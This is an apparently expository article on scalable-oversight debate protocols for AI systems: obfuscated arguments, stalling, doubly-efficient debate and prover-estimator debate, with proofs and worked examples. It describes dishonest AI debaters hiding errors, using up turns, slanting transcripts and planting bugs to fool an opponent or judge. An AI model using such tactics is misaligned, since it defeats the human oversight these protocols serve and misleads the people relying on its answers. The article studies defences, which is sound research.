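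The composite number stays within that limit because the proof that it has factors is short. The prime-counting question from the 2018 paper probably doesn't, because nobody knows a short written proof of the total.

A reader suggested that both debaters write out complete arguments at the start and then quote passages from each other's. The reply was that this works and is close to how the team would run debate in practice, but that it doesn't get beyond MA. Barnes and Christiano also note that the debate then adds little, because developers with enough computation to check every step could have both sides write out their proofs and check them with a model trained to imitate a human judge.

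### Amplification has the same problem

Amplification builds answers to hard questions from many small answers that people can check, without an opponent. A person splits a question into smaller questions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and use the improved model to answer the smaller questions in the next round. After many rounds, the model's answer should match the result of a huge tree of small human judgements.

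A comment under Barnes and Christiano's post describes the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a question split into smaller ones, some of which the model can't answer. Suppose someone splits "Is this number prime?" into 1,024 questions, each about whether one interval below the number's square root contains a factor. If exactly one interval does, a model that can't factor gets 1,023 questions right by always answering "no". The combined answer, that the number is prime, is wrong, even though nobody has lied and almost every answer a person might check is correct. The comment adds that people can't always tell such a tree of questions from one that splits the question well and gets the right answer, unless they unpack the entire tree.

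Without an opponent, no debater has a reason to look for splits that hide errors, but nobody has a reason to object to them either. A later reader couldn't find the fuller post promised in the comment, so the argument may never have gone beyond this sketch.

### Lies that take too long to refute

A dishonest debater can also win by using up the time. This differs from obfuscation because the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong and lacks only the time to say it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a simplified debate. A world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the debaters are asked for the value of some function f of these features. Both debaters see the whole list. They take turns revealing one feature and can't lie about it. After N turns each, the judge works out the expected value of f from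 the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to that value wins.

Kovařík and Carey then add a way to stall. They define S(x, y) as 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and as 1 in every other case, and they multiply f by S(x, y), where x and y are two further features. One can think of x = 1 as a problem and y = 1 as its solution. Both are so unlikely that S doesn't affect the judge's initial estimate. Now suppose that f is 1, that x and y both happen to be 1, and that the dishonest debater has answered 0. The debate goes like this:

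1. The dishonest debater reveals that x = 1.
2. The judge's estimate falls to 0, because y is almost certainly not 1.
3. The honest debater reveals that y = 1, which restores the estimate but uses up a turn.

In a stronger version, the solution consists of k features that must all equal 1, so answering one accusation takes k turns. If k is 5 and each debater has 20 turns, the honest debater can answer only four accusations.

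More turns solve this problem. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins if each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that matter to the question, because the honest debater can then reveal them all. With even one turn too few, the debate can end with the worst possible answer. Their example is the claim that K features all equal 1. To prove it, the honest debater has to reveal all K, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, however, could have a hundred times as many turns and still not know where the error is.

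Recursive debate would prevent much of the harm done by stalling. The debaters in this model can reveal only single features, and Kovařík and Carey expect that broader claims would save time. An honest debater could then claim that all five parts of the solution are in place. The opponent would have to pick one part to dispute, and one check would settle the dispute. But a dishonest debater could also assert a long conjunction in one sentence, and the honest opponent would then have to know which part is false. An obfuscated argument makes that difficult.

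Kovařík and Carey also propose a simple warning sign. If swapping the debaters' speaking order changes their payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth, because whoever speaks last can make claims that nobody has time to answer. This test wouldn't detect an obfuscated argument, since speaking last doesn't help an opponent who can't find the false step.

### A false theorem and its missing error

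Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. One case closely resembles an obfuscated argument, because someone proved the theorem false long before anyone could say where the original proof went wrong.

In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published an 18-page topology paper claiming that a certain algebraic structure with strict rules could represent every space, if one ignores differences that continuous deformation can remove. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published a proof that the claim is false. *Semi-strictification of $(\infty, n)$-categories* (2025) notes that it already fails in dimension three. But Simpson couldn't identify a mistake in the 1991 paper, though he suspected it involved units, the operations that leave things unchanged.

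According to the magazine Nautilus, Voevodsky spent years going through the details and remained convinced that the result was right until the autumn of 2013, when he confirmed the error. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) reports that mathematicians largely sided with Simpson but that it was still unclear where the mistake was. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) explains in general terms that the proof failed because Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated its diagrams could be. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traces the mistake to a sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4 that begins with "Therefore" and asserts that a series of elementary changes leads from one diagram to another. This paper, which appeared 29 years after the proof was published and 22 years after Simpson's refutation, gives a counterexample.

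This case only partly resembles an obfuscated argument. Kapranov and Voevodsky weren't trying to deceive anyone, and specialists eventually found the error, so finding it was hard but not intractable. Perhaps few people looked for it. Still, one of the proof's authors went 15 years without accepting a refutation that didn't locate the error, and a judge without his training would have had less basis for judging the proof.

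A faulty step doesn't prove that the conclusion is false, either. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky records that he also found that the proof of a key lemma in another of his papers was wrong. Later lecture notes gave a corrected argument.

### Knowledge that comes from patterns

Mathematicians can write down their reasons, but much of what an expert or a model knows comes from seeing many examples. Recursive debate handles this kind of knowledge badly, as in Barnes's example of the physicist who prefers to reason about energy rather than forces. Barnes and Christiano suggested a separate method for this kind of knowledge, imitative generalisation, which aims to find out what a human would believe after seeing all the data the model has seen.

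Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photographs of dogs. The people who are to label them don't know the breeds. They have one set of photographs with labels, in which every husky stands on snow, and another set without labels, in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on the labelled set may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly and fails on grass. Imitative generalisation works as follows:

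1. Search through possible instructions z for labelling the photographs, such as a text which explains that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like.
2. Train one model to predict how plausible people find z before they see any data, and another to predict how likely they think a label y is for a photograph x if they accept z.
3. Choose the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over the labelled photographs.
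4. Give this z to people, have them label photographs from the other set, and train a final model on their labels.

The snow rule and the wolf rule explain the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum doesn't favour either. The term log P(z) favours the wolf rule, because people find it much more plausible that a breed's name refers to the dog than to the ground it stands on. In Bayesian terms, P(z) is the human's prior, and the method makes the update the human would make if they had time to study every photograph. The models only predict human judgements on the kind of material they trained on, and people do the generalising from snow to grass.

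The main difficulty is the form of z. A text that contained everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that words can efficiently convey some kinds of knowledge, such as how proteins fold. Her alternative is a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears. People could then use the network without understanding every calculation, but someone would have to make sure that the notes are true. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs as well as a correct note would. Barnes hopes that people would notice such mistakes because the network's structure wouldn't match the notes.

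She also suggests that debate or amplification could help people work with a z too long to read. This could bring back the original problem, since a long z may contain a few errors that neither the people nor their assistants can find.

Barnes herself called the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". A follow-up post on learning a "smooth prior" appeared in April 2022, but the main theoretical work on obfuscated arguments, in the 2024 post and by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps to arguments made of steps and changes the rules of debate instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate as approaches to supervising AI on tasks too complex for people to check, but not imitative generalisation.

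## Doubly-efficient debate: writing out the whole argument

An obfuscated argument works because the debaters can't search all of it for the error. One remedy is to allow only arguments that they can search in full. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one AI system writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other system checks every step and may dispute one, and a person judges only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

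*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the need with Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted laws for New York State. He used a few well-placed phrases to give himself powers that the legislators didn't notice when they voted. A second drafter with the same skill and a reason to expose him could have pointed out those phrases, and the legislators would have needed to read only those.

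### One transcript and one disputed step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a task as a set of instructions, M, that someone could follow step by step on an input x to reach a "yes" or a "no". Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers, and others require judgement, such as deciding whether two clauses of a contract conflict. They model each judgement step as a query to a human-judgement oracle, which represents asking a person a small question and taking the answer as correct. T is the total number of steps.

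Suppose debater A claims that the answer is "yes" and debater B denies it. The debate then has three moves:

1. A writes out the transcript, meaning the result of every step, including A's prediction of what a person would say at each step that needs judgement.
2. B points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on. If the step is right, A wins, and if it is wrong, B wins.

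Suppose the instructions for checking a 2,000-clause contract are to ask whether each pair of clauses conflicts. That makes 1,999,000 questions, which would take a lawyer more than 16 years of full-time work at a minute each. In the debate, A answers all of them and concludes that the contract has no conflicts. B also answers them and compares its answers with A's. If clauses 212 and 1,740 conflict, A has either given a wrong answer about that pair or drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow from its answers. B points to the mistake, and the lawyer reads only those two clauses to check it.

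An honest A wins because every step B could point to is correct. An honest B wins because it can follow the instructions itself and find the first step where its transcript differs from A's. All earlier steps agree, so A's result at that step can't follow from them. A dishonest A with unlimited computing power can choose where to put the error, but it still can't reach a false result without one.

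The theorem covers every yes-or-no problem that such instructions can decide. Up to constant factors, the honest debater needs T log T time, and the judge needs l log T time, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The protocol needs at most one human judgement, however large T is. Completeness is 1 and soundness is 0, so the honest side always wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which A never writes out the transcript. A says what the complete state of the computation is halfway through, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half. For a million steps this takes 20 rounds. This is a recursive debate that follows a single path, but obfuscation fails here too, because B can run the instructions from the start of each half and see which one ends in the wrong state. These checks take B about 2T steps in total, since the first takes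 about T and each later one takes half as many as the one before. So the honest side is safe because it has enough compute to work out every subclaim itself, whether or not anyone writes them all down.

### What happens to the earlier obfuscated arguments

In the RSA-2048 debate, nobody can judge in a single small step whether a prime factor lies below or above X. Under the new rules, the dishonest debater would have to support its claims with steps that people can check, such as about 2¹⁰²⁴ trial divisions, which is too many for any debater to write out. The honest debater can still write out its primality test.

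The tree with 1,024 leaves and one false leaf is short enough to write out in full, so the opponent can check every leaf before choosing one to dispute. The version with coins in sealed envelopes doesn't fit the model, because it relies on claims that neither debater can settle, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict what a person would say about any step.

They concede that this strong assumption may overestimate the power of AI systems. The physics trees of 2020 had only a few dozen nodes, so length alone doesn't explain why their errors were hard to find. The debaters and judges were unsure about individual steps, and writing out every node wouldn't have removed that uncertainty.

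The protocol also stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano set. In a further version, A first proposes a solution, such as a plan, and then writes out the argument that it works. This covers problems in NP and, with noisy judgement, MA, where the steps may now include questions to people. Barnes and Christiano remarked that debate adds little here, because a model that imitates a human judge could check every step, but developers would then have to trust the imitation. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters prepare using their own predictions of human judgement, but a real person settles the dispute, so a debater that relies on a wrong prediction can lose. This protection fails if the debaters are copies of one model and mispredict people in the same way, because B then has no reason to object. The theorem assumes accurate predictions, which excludes this case.

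Real people take part only in training. When the system is in use, the debate still runs, and developers accept A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat each judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so that every question has some probability of getting a "yes". Two honest runs of the same instructions may now produce different transcripts, and B can't show that A lied just by getting another answer. The debate instead goes through the steps one at a time:

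1. A states the probability that the result of the step is "yes".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is no larger than A's probability, the transcript records "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. B may stop the debate and dispute A's probability.

If A states 0.75 and the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, their sum is 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the transcript records "yes". If A could choose the recorded answer, it could state the correct 75% and then record "no" whenever that suited its case. The shared random number prevents this because it is uniformly random as long as one debater picks its number uniformly at random, whatever the other picks. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither can adjust its number after seeing the other's.

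If B never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript decides the outcome. If B stops it, the judge puts the disputed question to many people, and A wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to the probability A stated.

One example in the paper is a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Suppose A drops a study and states that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. B thinks the figure is nearer 40% and stops the debate. If the judge asks 100 people and 41 see a flaw, A loses without anyone having to review the other studies.

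### Why single answers must not matter too much

Neither the debaters nor the judge can measure a probability exactly, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors in what A states. This is safe only if small errors at every step can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the instructions to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any alternative oracle O′,

|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × (largest change in the probability of any one answer).

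If K is 2 and no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than two points.

The paper contrasts an average with a parity check. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", and then each person's chance of answering "yes" rises to 0.1%. If the instructions are to pick one person at random and report their answer, the probability of reporting "yes" rises from 0 to 0.1%, so K is about 1. If the instructions are to report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, the probability of reporting "yes" rises from 0 to about 43%, so K is at least 432.

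A long conjunctive argument is just as fragile. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each judged by one randomly chosen person, and passes only if every step is approved. If everyone would approve every step, it passes with certainty. If only 99.9% of people would approve each step, it passes 37% of the time, so K is at least 632. The instructions can reduce this sensitivity by having several people judge each step and taking the majority answer. If 90% of people judge each step correctly, majority votes of 25 people get all 1,000 steps right about 99.98% of the time, and this falls only to about 99.95% if 89% do. Majority votes don't reduce the sensitivity for steps on which people are evenly split.

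### How many judgements it takes

The costs below leave out constant factors. S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Noisy judgement | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

With noisy judgement, completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. It can't win every time, because the instructions need to give the right answer only two times in three. If developers run 101 independent debates and take the majority result, the honest side wins about 98% of the time.

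The number of judgements is constant but can be very large. In the published protocol, d is 150 times K, rounded up, and the judge asks 192 d² ln 100 people and rejects A's probability if it is off by 1/(4d) or more. With K = 1, d is 150, the tolerance is a sixth of a percentage point, and the judge needs about 19.9 million answers to a single question. A tighter standard inequality reduces this to about 3.3 million. No developer would pay for that many answers, but the number is the same for a thousand steps as for a trillion, which is what the theorem is about.

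The number of answers needed is large mainly because the tolerance is tight. A hundred people are enough to tell 75% from 40%, as in the caffeine example. A tolerance ten times looser would require about 199,000 answers and leave the honest side a smaller margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The constants in the Lean version differ, and they advise readers to trust those if in doubt.

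The number of judgements the judge must make also grows with the square of K. When K reaches the square root of T, the judge must make on the order of T judgements, so the debate no longer saves any work. For the parity check on 1,000 people, K is far larger than the square root of T.

The noisy version covers disagreement between people but not mistakes they share. If 90% of people overlook a flaw in a study, A wins by predicting that 90% will overlook it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. In the slides for their conference talk, they list the danger that debaters exploit questions people systematically get wrong.

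### Why one AI system is not enough

A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak, polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE with help from a single powerful system that it doesn't trust. This raises the question of why anyone needs a second debater.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x·y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The checker can then put in other numbers, such as x = 7 and y = 12, which make "x and y" equal 84, and test whether the system's claims are consistent there. A false claim about a polynomial is wrong at almost every point, so a few random tests will probably expose it.

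A question put to a person has no such extension. A lawyer can say whether two clauses conflict, but has no answer for a contract in which one letter has been replaced by the number 7. The checker can use the arithmetic only when it can see the steps of the computation, and nobody can write out a person's judgement as a formula. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, IP = PSPACE is false in general once the computation may consult a black box. The PCP theorem, which lets a checker test a suitably encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits, also fails in general in that case.

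A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Results about human oversight need this property because the proofs model people as black boxes. Debate has this property. In the 2018 proof, the two sides alternate moves and the judge runs H once at the end, and the argument still holds if H includes a question to a person. The protocols above also relativise, since B only points to a step and the judge only asks about it. The second debater makes up for the tests that the judge can't carry out on a person. If the judge is a program whose code everyone can read, the single-system methods remain available.

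### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the input and the debate a judge must look at. They describe computations as circuits, networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the address of a gate he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, then that gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the address has 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in all. In general, the judge reads at most 3 bits more than log₂ of the circuit's size.

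The same idea applies to the judge's own work. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge would normally run H on the whole transcript. Instead, Alice writes out that calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to a gate. So for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Conversely, any problem that a judge can decide by reading so few bits is in PSPACE, if the computation can use a fixed helper text for each input length.

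The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about a million positions across all possible debates. If the answer may depend on any bit of a longer input, there is some bit that matters which the judge can never read. Choosing at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits. Proving that some explicit problem needs much more would be hard, because a problem in NP that needed log₂ n + 6 bits would require circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such lower bound anyone has proved is about 5n.

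Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic by their own formula, since a judge whose calculation takes 10¹² gates would read up to 43 bits. That is still very little, but bits are a poor measure of human effort, because a lawyer may need an afternoon to decide whether two clauses conflict, and the answer is one bit.

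The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This is harmless when the circuit is small enough to evaluate, because Bob can check every gate. For the harder problems in PSPACE, the debaters still have to play optimally before the judge's calculation begins, and a debater with limited computation may be unable to. The 2026 result therefore does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can read so little when the debaters are limited, and whether debates between actual language models behave this way.

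### Accurate steps and a slanted transcript

Even when the right side wins, it has some freedom in how it argues. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in the protocol for noisy judgement. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, which nobody asked about. In the mathematical version, the debater shifts all its stated probabilities slightly in one direction. Each shift stays within the tolerance, so the debater wins about as often as before, but over many steps the transcript can reveal a good deal about the unrelated question. As a partial remedy, they let the opponent also dispute a consistent drift over a series of recent steps. The judge then has to check every step in that series, and the remedy limits only this way of slanting a transcript.

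### Arguments too long for anyone to write

Doubly-efficient debate needs a complete argument that both debaters can feasibly go through, made up of steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only where a person could in principle check the answer by reading the entire transcript. The slides for their talk still list obfuscated arguments as future work.

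Even a polynomial increase in length can make a transcript of this kind far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an argument that every AI computation should have such a transcript. The argument rests on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, so a version in steps that people can judge should be only polynomially longer than the AI system's own. If the length is squared, for example, a computation of a billion steps becomes a transcript of 10¹⁸ steps, which would take a machine writing a billion steps per second more than 30 years.

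Training can produce this kind of gap. A language model may learn a shortcut that answers a question in a few steps. To justify the shortcut to someone who doesn't share it, the model might have to go through the examples it learned from, which could make the argument about as long as the training data.

The 2024 post models the gap with a second oracle, which represents what the debaters know from such shortcuts. It answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and can answer everything the human-judgement oracle can and more. Each of its answers can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge. The debaters can write a short transcript using the second oracle's answers and expand only the disputed answer, as in any recursive debate.

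Obfuscated arguments become possible again when the second oracle can answer "don't know". A dishonest A can answer "no" to each of 1,000 questions to which that oracle answers "don't know". If one of A's answers is wrong, neither debater knows which, and the saving is lost. The original protocol has no such questions, because the debaters can predict every answer the human-judgement oracle would give.

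Brown-Cohen and colleagues end the earlier paper by asking for a form of debate in which the honest side always has an efficient strategy, even though nobody can write out the full argument for a person to check. Their later proposal, prover-estimator debate, brings back recursion and requires the opponent to give probabilities instead of locating the error.

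## Prover-estimator debate: rewards for finding errors in probability estimates

In ordinary recursive debate, the honest opponent has to choose which subclaim to attack, and when the argument is obfuscated, it can only guess. Prover-estimator debate takes this choice away from the opponent. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show which of these probabilities are wrong and whether they are too high or too low. If neither system knows where the argument fails, the prover can't do this reliably, so it gains nothing by hiding an error.

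*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates the idea with a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer will struggle to say where they are, and the person who wrote it may not know either. The reviewer can much more easily estimate how likely bugs are. The description below follows the rules as Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised them in July 2026.

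### The rules

The prover starts by answering a question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes". A random number generator that both sides trust then draws "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover gets a small initial reward.

Each round after that is about one claim, to which the estimator has already given a probability:

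1. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the answers, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations.
4. The random number generator draws one combination from this distribution. A fixed rule then determines whether the claim would be true if those were the right answers. In a conjunctive argument, the claim is true only if all the subclaims are.
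5. Count the result as 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and subtract the earlier probability. The prover receives this difference if it said "too low", the negative of it if it said "too high", and nothing if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
6. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The next round is about that subclaim and the probability the estimator's distribution gives it.

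In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and that person's verdict replaces the draw. If the judge needs to see evidence, such as a passage of the argument, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies it, so the prover can't tailor the evidence to the path the debate has taken.

Suppose the estimator has given a claim a probability of 60% and the prover says that this is too low. If the claim is true 80% of the time under the estimator's new distribution, the prover gains 0.2 on average. If it is true only 50% of the time, the prover loses 0.1 on average. The prover must commit before it sees the new distribution, so it can expect to gain only if it can predict which way the estimator's probability will move.

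Later rounds count for more, which lets an honest prover recover whatever a lying estimator won from it earlier. The weights depend on ρ, which measures how far small errors about subclaims can shift the conclusion. If there are d rounds before the human judgement, the initial reward has weight 1/ρ^(d+1), and each later stage counts ρ times as much as the one before, up to a weight of 1 for the human judgement. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, the initial reward has weight 1/64 and the later weights are 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

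### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose the prover claims that a program has no bugs and supports this with ten subclaims, one for each block of code. The program has failed a test of its overall output, so both systems know that it has a bug. Exactly one block contains the bug, and neither system has any idea which.

An honest estimator first assigns a probability of 0 to the claim that the program has no bugs. When it sees the ten subclaims, it assigns 0.1 to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false, and 0 to all the others. Each subclaim is true in nine of these ten combinations, so its probability is 0.9. But the ten are never all true together, so the conclusion still has probability 0. The prover gains nothing in this round, because the new estimates agree exactly with the old one.

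The prover now picks a subclaim and bets on the estimator's 0.9. If the debate has reached the human judge, these are the possible results:

| The prover says 0.9 is | Subclaim true (9 times in 10) | Subclaim false (1 time in 10) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

The prover's choice of subclaim makes no difference. A prover that says "too low" usually wins a little, but its occasional large losses cancel these gains.

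The estimator has to give a joint distribution for this to work. If it gave each block a probability of 0.9 and treated the blocks as independent, all ten would be true with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That contradicts its earlier estimate of 0, and a prover that had called the 0 too low would gain 0.35 on average before weighting. Barnes and Christiano's rule about conditional answers served the same purpose, and prover-estimator debate bases its rewards on that idea.

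The prover can continue to obfuscate by splitting the block it picked into ten smaller pieces. There is a 90% chance that the block is fine and a 10% chance that exactly one piece is faulty. The estimator therefore gives 0.9 to the combination in which all ten pieces are fine and 0.01 to each combination with one faulty piece, so each piece has a 0.99 chance of being fine. After six such splits, that chance is 0.999999.

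The judge then almost certainly looks at a correct piece of code. In ordinary recursive debate, the prover would win. Under the new rules, a prover that called the last estimate too low gains a millionth, but in one debate in a million it loses almost 1, so its bets earn nothing on average. It doesn't get the initial reward either, because an estimate of 0 means the draw never matches the claim that the program has no bugs. A prover that admitted the bug would have received that reward. The debate can therefore reward the right answer even though nobody has found the bug.

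The same strategy works for the composite number. The estimator runs the primality test, assigns "this number is prime" a probability of almost 0, and spreads its uncertainty about the smallest factor over the intervals that might contain it. A prover could consistently gain reward from these estimates only if it had some information about where the factor is.

### What the estimator has to know

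The estimator's 0.9 for every block is safe only if the prover knows no more than the estimator about where the bug is. Suppose the prover knows that the bug is in one of the first five blocks, perhaps because it put the bug there. It picks one of the last five, says that 0.9 is too low, and gains 0.1 every time. If the estimator also knew this, it would give each of the first five blocks 0.8 and each of the last five 1, and the prover's average gain would be 0 again.

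An honest opponent in recursive debate has to find the flaw, while an honest estimator only has to avoid errors that the prover can predict. A skilled programmer might find the bug in an hour and give better estimates than 0.9 for every block, but the estimator loses nothing by giving 0.9 if the prover can't find the bug either.

A reader commenting on the post asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two systems have access to the same heuristics, which in practice means they are the same model or similar ones. He thought a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar estimator that can also see the prover's thoughts or context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expected it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. He wrote that the method needs "some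 kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", where A is the prover and B is the estimator.

This condition is weaker than requiring the opponent to solve every subclaim, but it is still hard to meet. A model that plants a bug in a program has information that a second copy, reading only the finished code, must work out. The second copy may have the same information as the first if it also sees the complete reasoning that led to the bug.

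### Estimates that the prover can't tell from the truth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can protect itself in this way against any prover. Let x be a question, L(x) the right answer, A(x) the prover's answer and V the prover's total reward. For any prover and any tolerance η above 0, there is an estimator for which

E[V] < P[A(x) = L(x)] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here E[V] is the prover's average reward over the questions, and P[A(x) = L(x)] is the share it answers correctly. This bound is the protocol's soundness theorem. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, a prover that answers three quarters of the questions correctly earns at most about 0.0117 plus η, while the initial reward for always being right is about 0.0156. The way the prover splits its claims and places its bets can add at most η to its average reward. The theorem doesn't require the subclaims to be solvable or the argument to be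 stable.

Leaving out constant factors, the estimator needs

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

steps, where n is the length of the question in bits. A step may consist of running the prover once, so this measures the estimator's effort relative to the prover's. It doesn't depend on how hard it is to find the right answers.

The proof relies on an idea from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either what really happened or random draws from the program's predicted probabilities, and it has to tell which. If no test available to the board can do this noticeably better than guessing, the program's predictions are indistinguishable from the truth for that board.

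Such predictions can be far from the truth. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible test shows who is in which half. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival is off by 50 percentage points for every patient. Yet anyone with limited computing power would be unable to distinguish random draws from its predictions from the real outcomes. Dwork and colleagues describe 50% as the best computationally feasible understanding of such a case.

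In the debate, the prover takes the place of the medical board. Write h(x) for the estimator's distribution over the combinations of answers and g(x) for the combination that is actually right. A test f looks at the question, a combination z and the estimator's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, up to a margin δ, if every test f in the permitted set satisfies

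|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from g(x) − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from h(x)| < δ.

The permitted tests include everything the prover calculates when it places a bet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimates as follows:

1. Give every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that distinguishes the estimates from the right answers by at least δ.
3. Shift the estimates slightly in the direction that makes this test less successful, and adjust them so that they are still probabilities.
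4. Repeat until no permitted test succeeds.

For example, the prover may have noticed that bugs tend to occur in code that handles dates. If the estimator ignores this pattern, a test that looks for date-handling code will succeed, and the estimates will shift until they reflect the pattern. The prover may know other patterns too, and each leads to further corrections.

This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, which improves an answer through many small corrections. By a known bound on the method, the tests succeed by at most 3·√(2^q / T) on average over T corrections. Since the procedure continues only while some test succeeds by at least δ, it stops after at most 9 · 2^q / δ² corrections. With ten subclaims (q = 10) and a margin of δ = 0.01, the limit is about 92 million corrections. The finished estimator applies the stored corrections to each question it receives, running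 the prover when a correction requires it.

The rest of the proof shows that indistinguishable estimates limit the prover's reward. In each round, the prover bets on the difference between the estimator's old probability for a claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. Replacing the new estimates with the right answers to the subclaims changes the prover's average reward by less than δ, since otherwise its bet would be a successful test. Replacing the old probability with the right answer to the claim also changes the average reward by less than δ, for the same reason. After both replacements, the prover is betting on the difference between the right answer to the claim and what the right answers to the subclaims imply, which is 0. So its actual average reward was below 2δ.

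The last round works in almost the same way, except that the truth comes from the human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose δ = η/(2d + 1) to keep the total from all the rounds within η. Only the initial reward remains. The estimator's opening probability is also indistinguishable from the truth, so the prover can't collect this reward much more often than it gives the right answer.

### Why the prover has to commit first

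The estimator in the theorem guards against one particular prover. A different prover may notice patterns the first one missed and bet on them, so the order in which the two sides settle on their strategies matters.

Game theorists describe this with a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, equilibrium. The leader commits to a strategy, knowing that the follower will see it and reply as well as it can. Here the prover leads and the estimator follows. An honest prover can commit first because its strategy of telling the truth doesn't depend on the opponent. If its arguments are stable, it receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power.

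If a prover commits to a strategy that gives wrong answers to a share γ of the questions, the estimator's best reply limits the prover's reward to about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1). The prover could get about 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, so γ has to be small at equilibrium.

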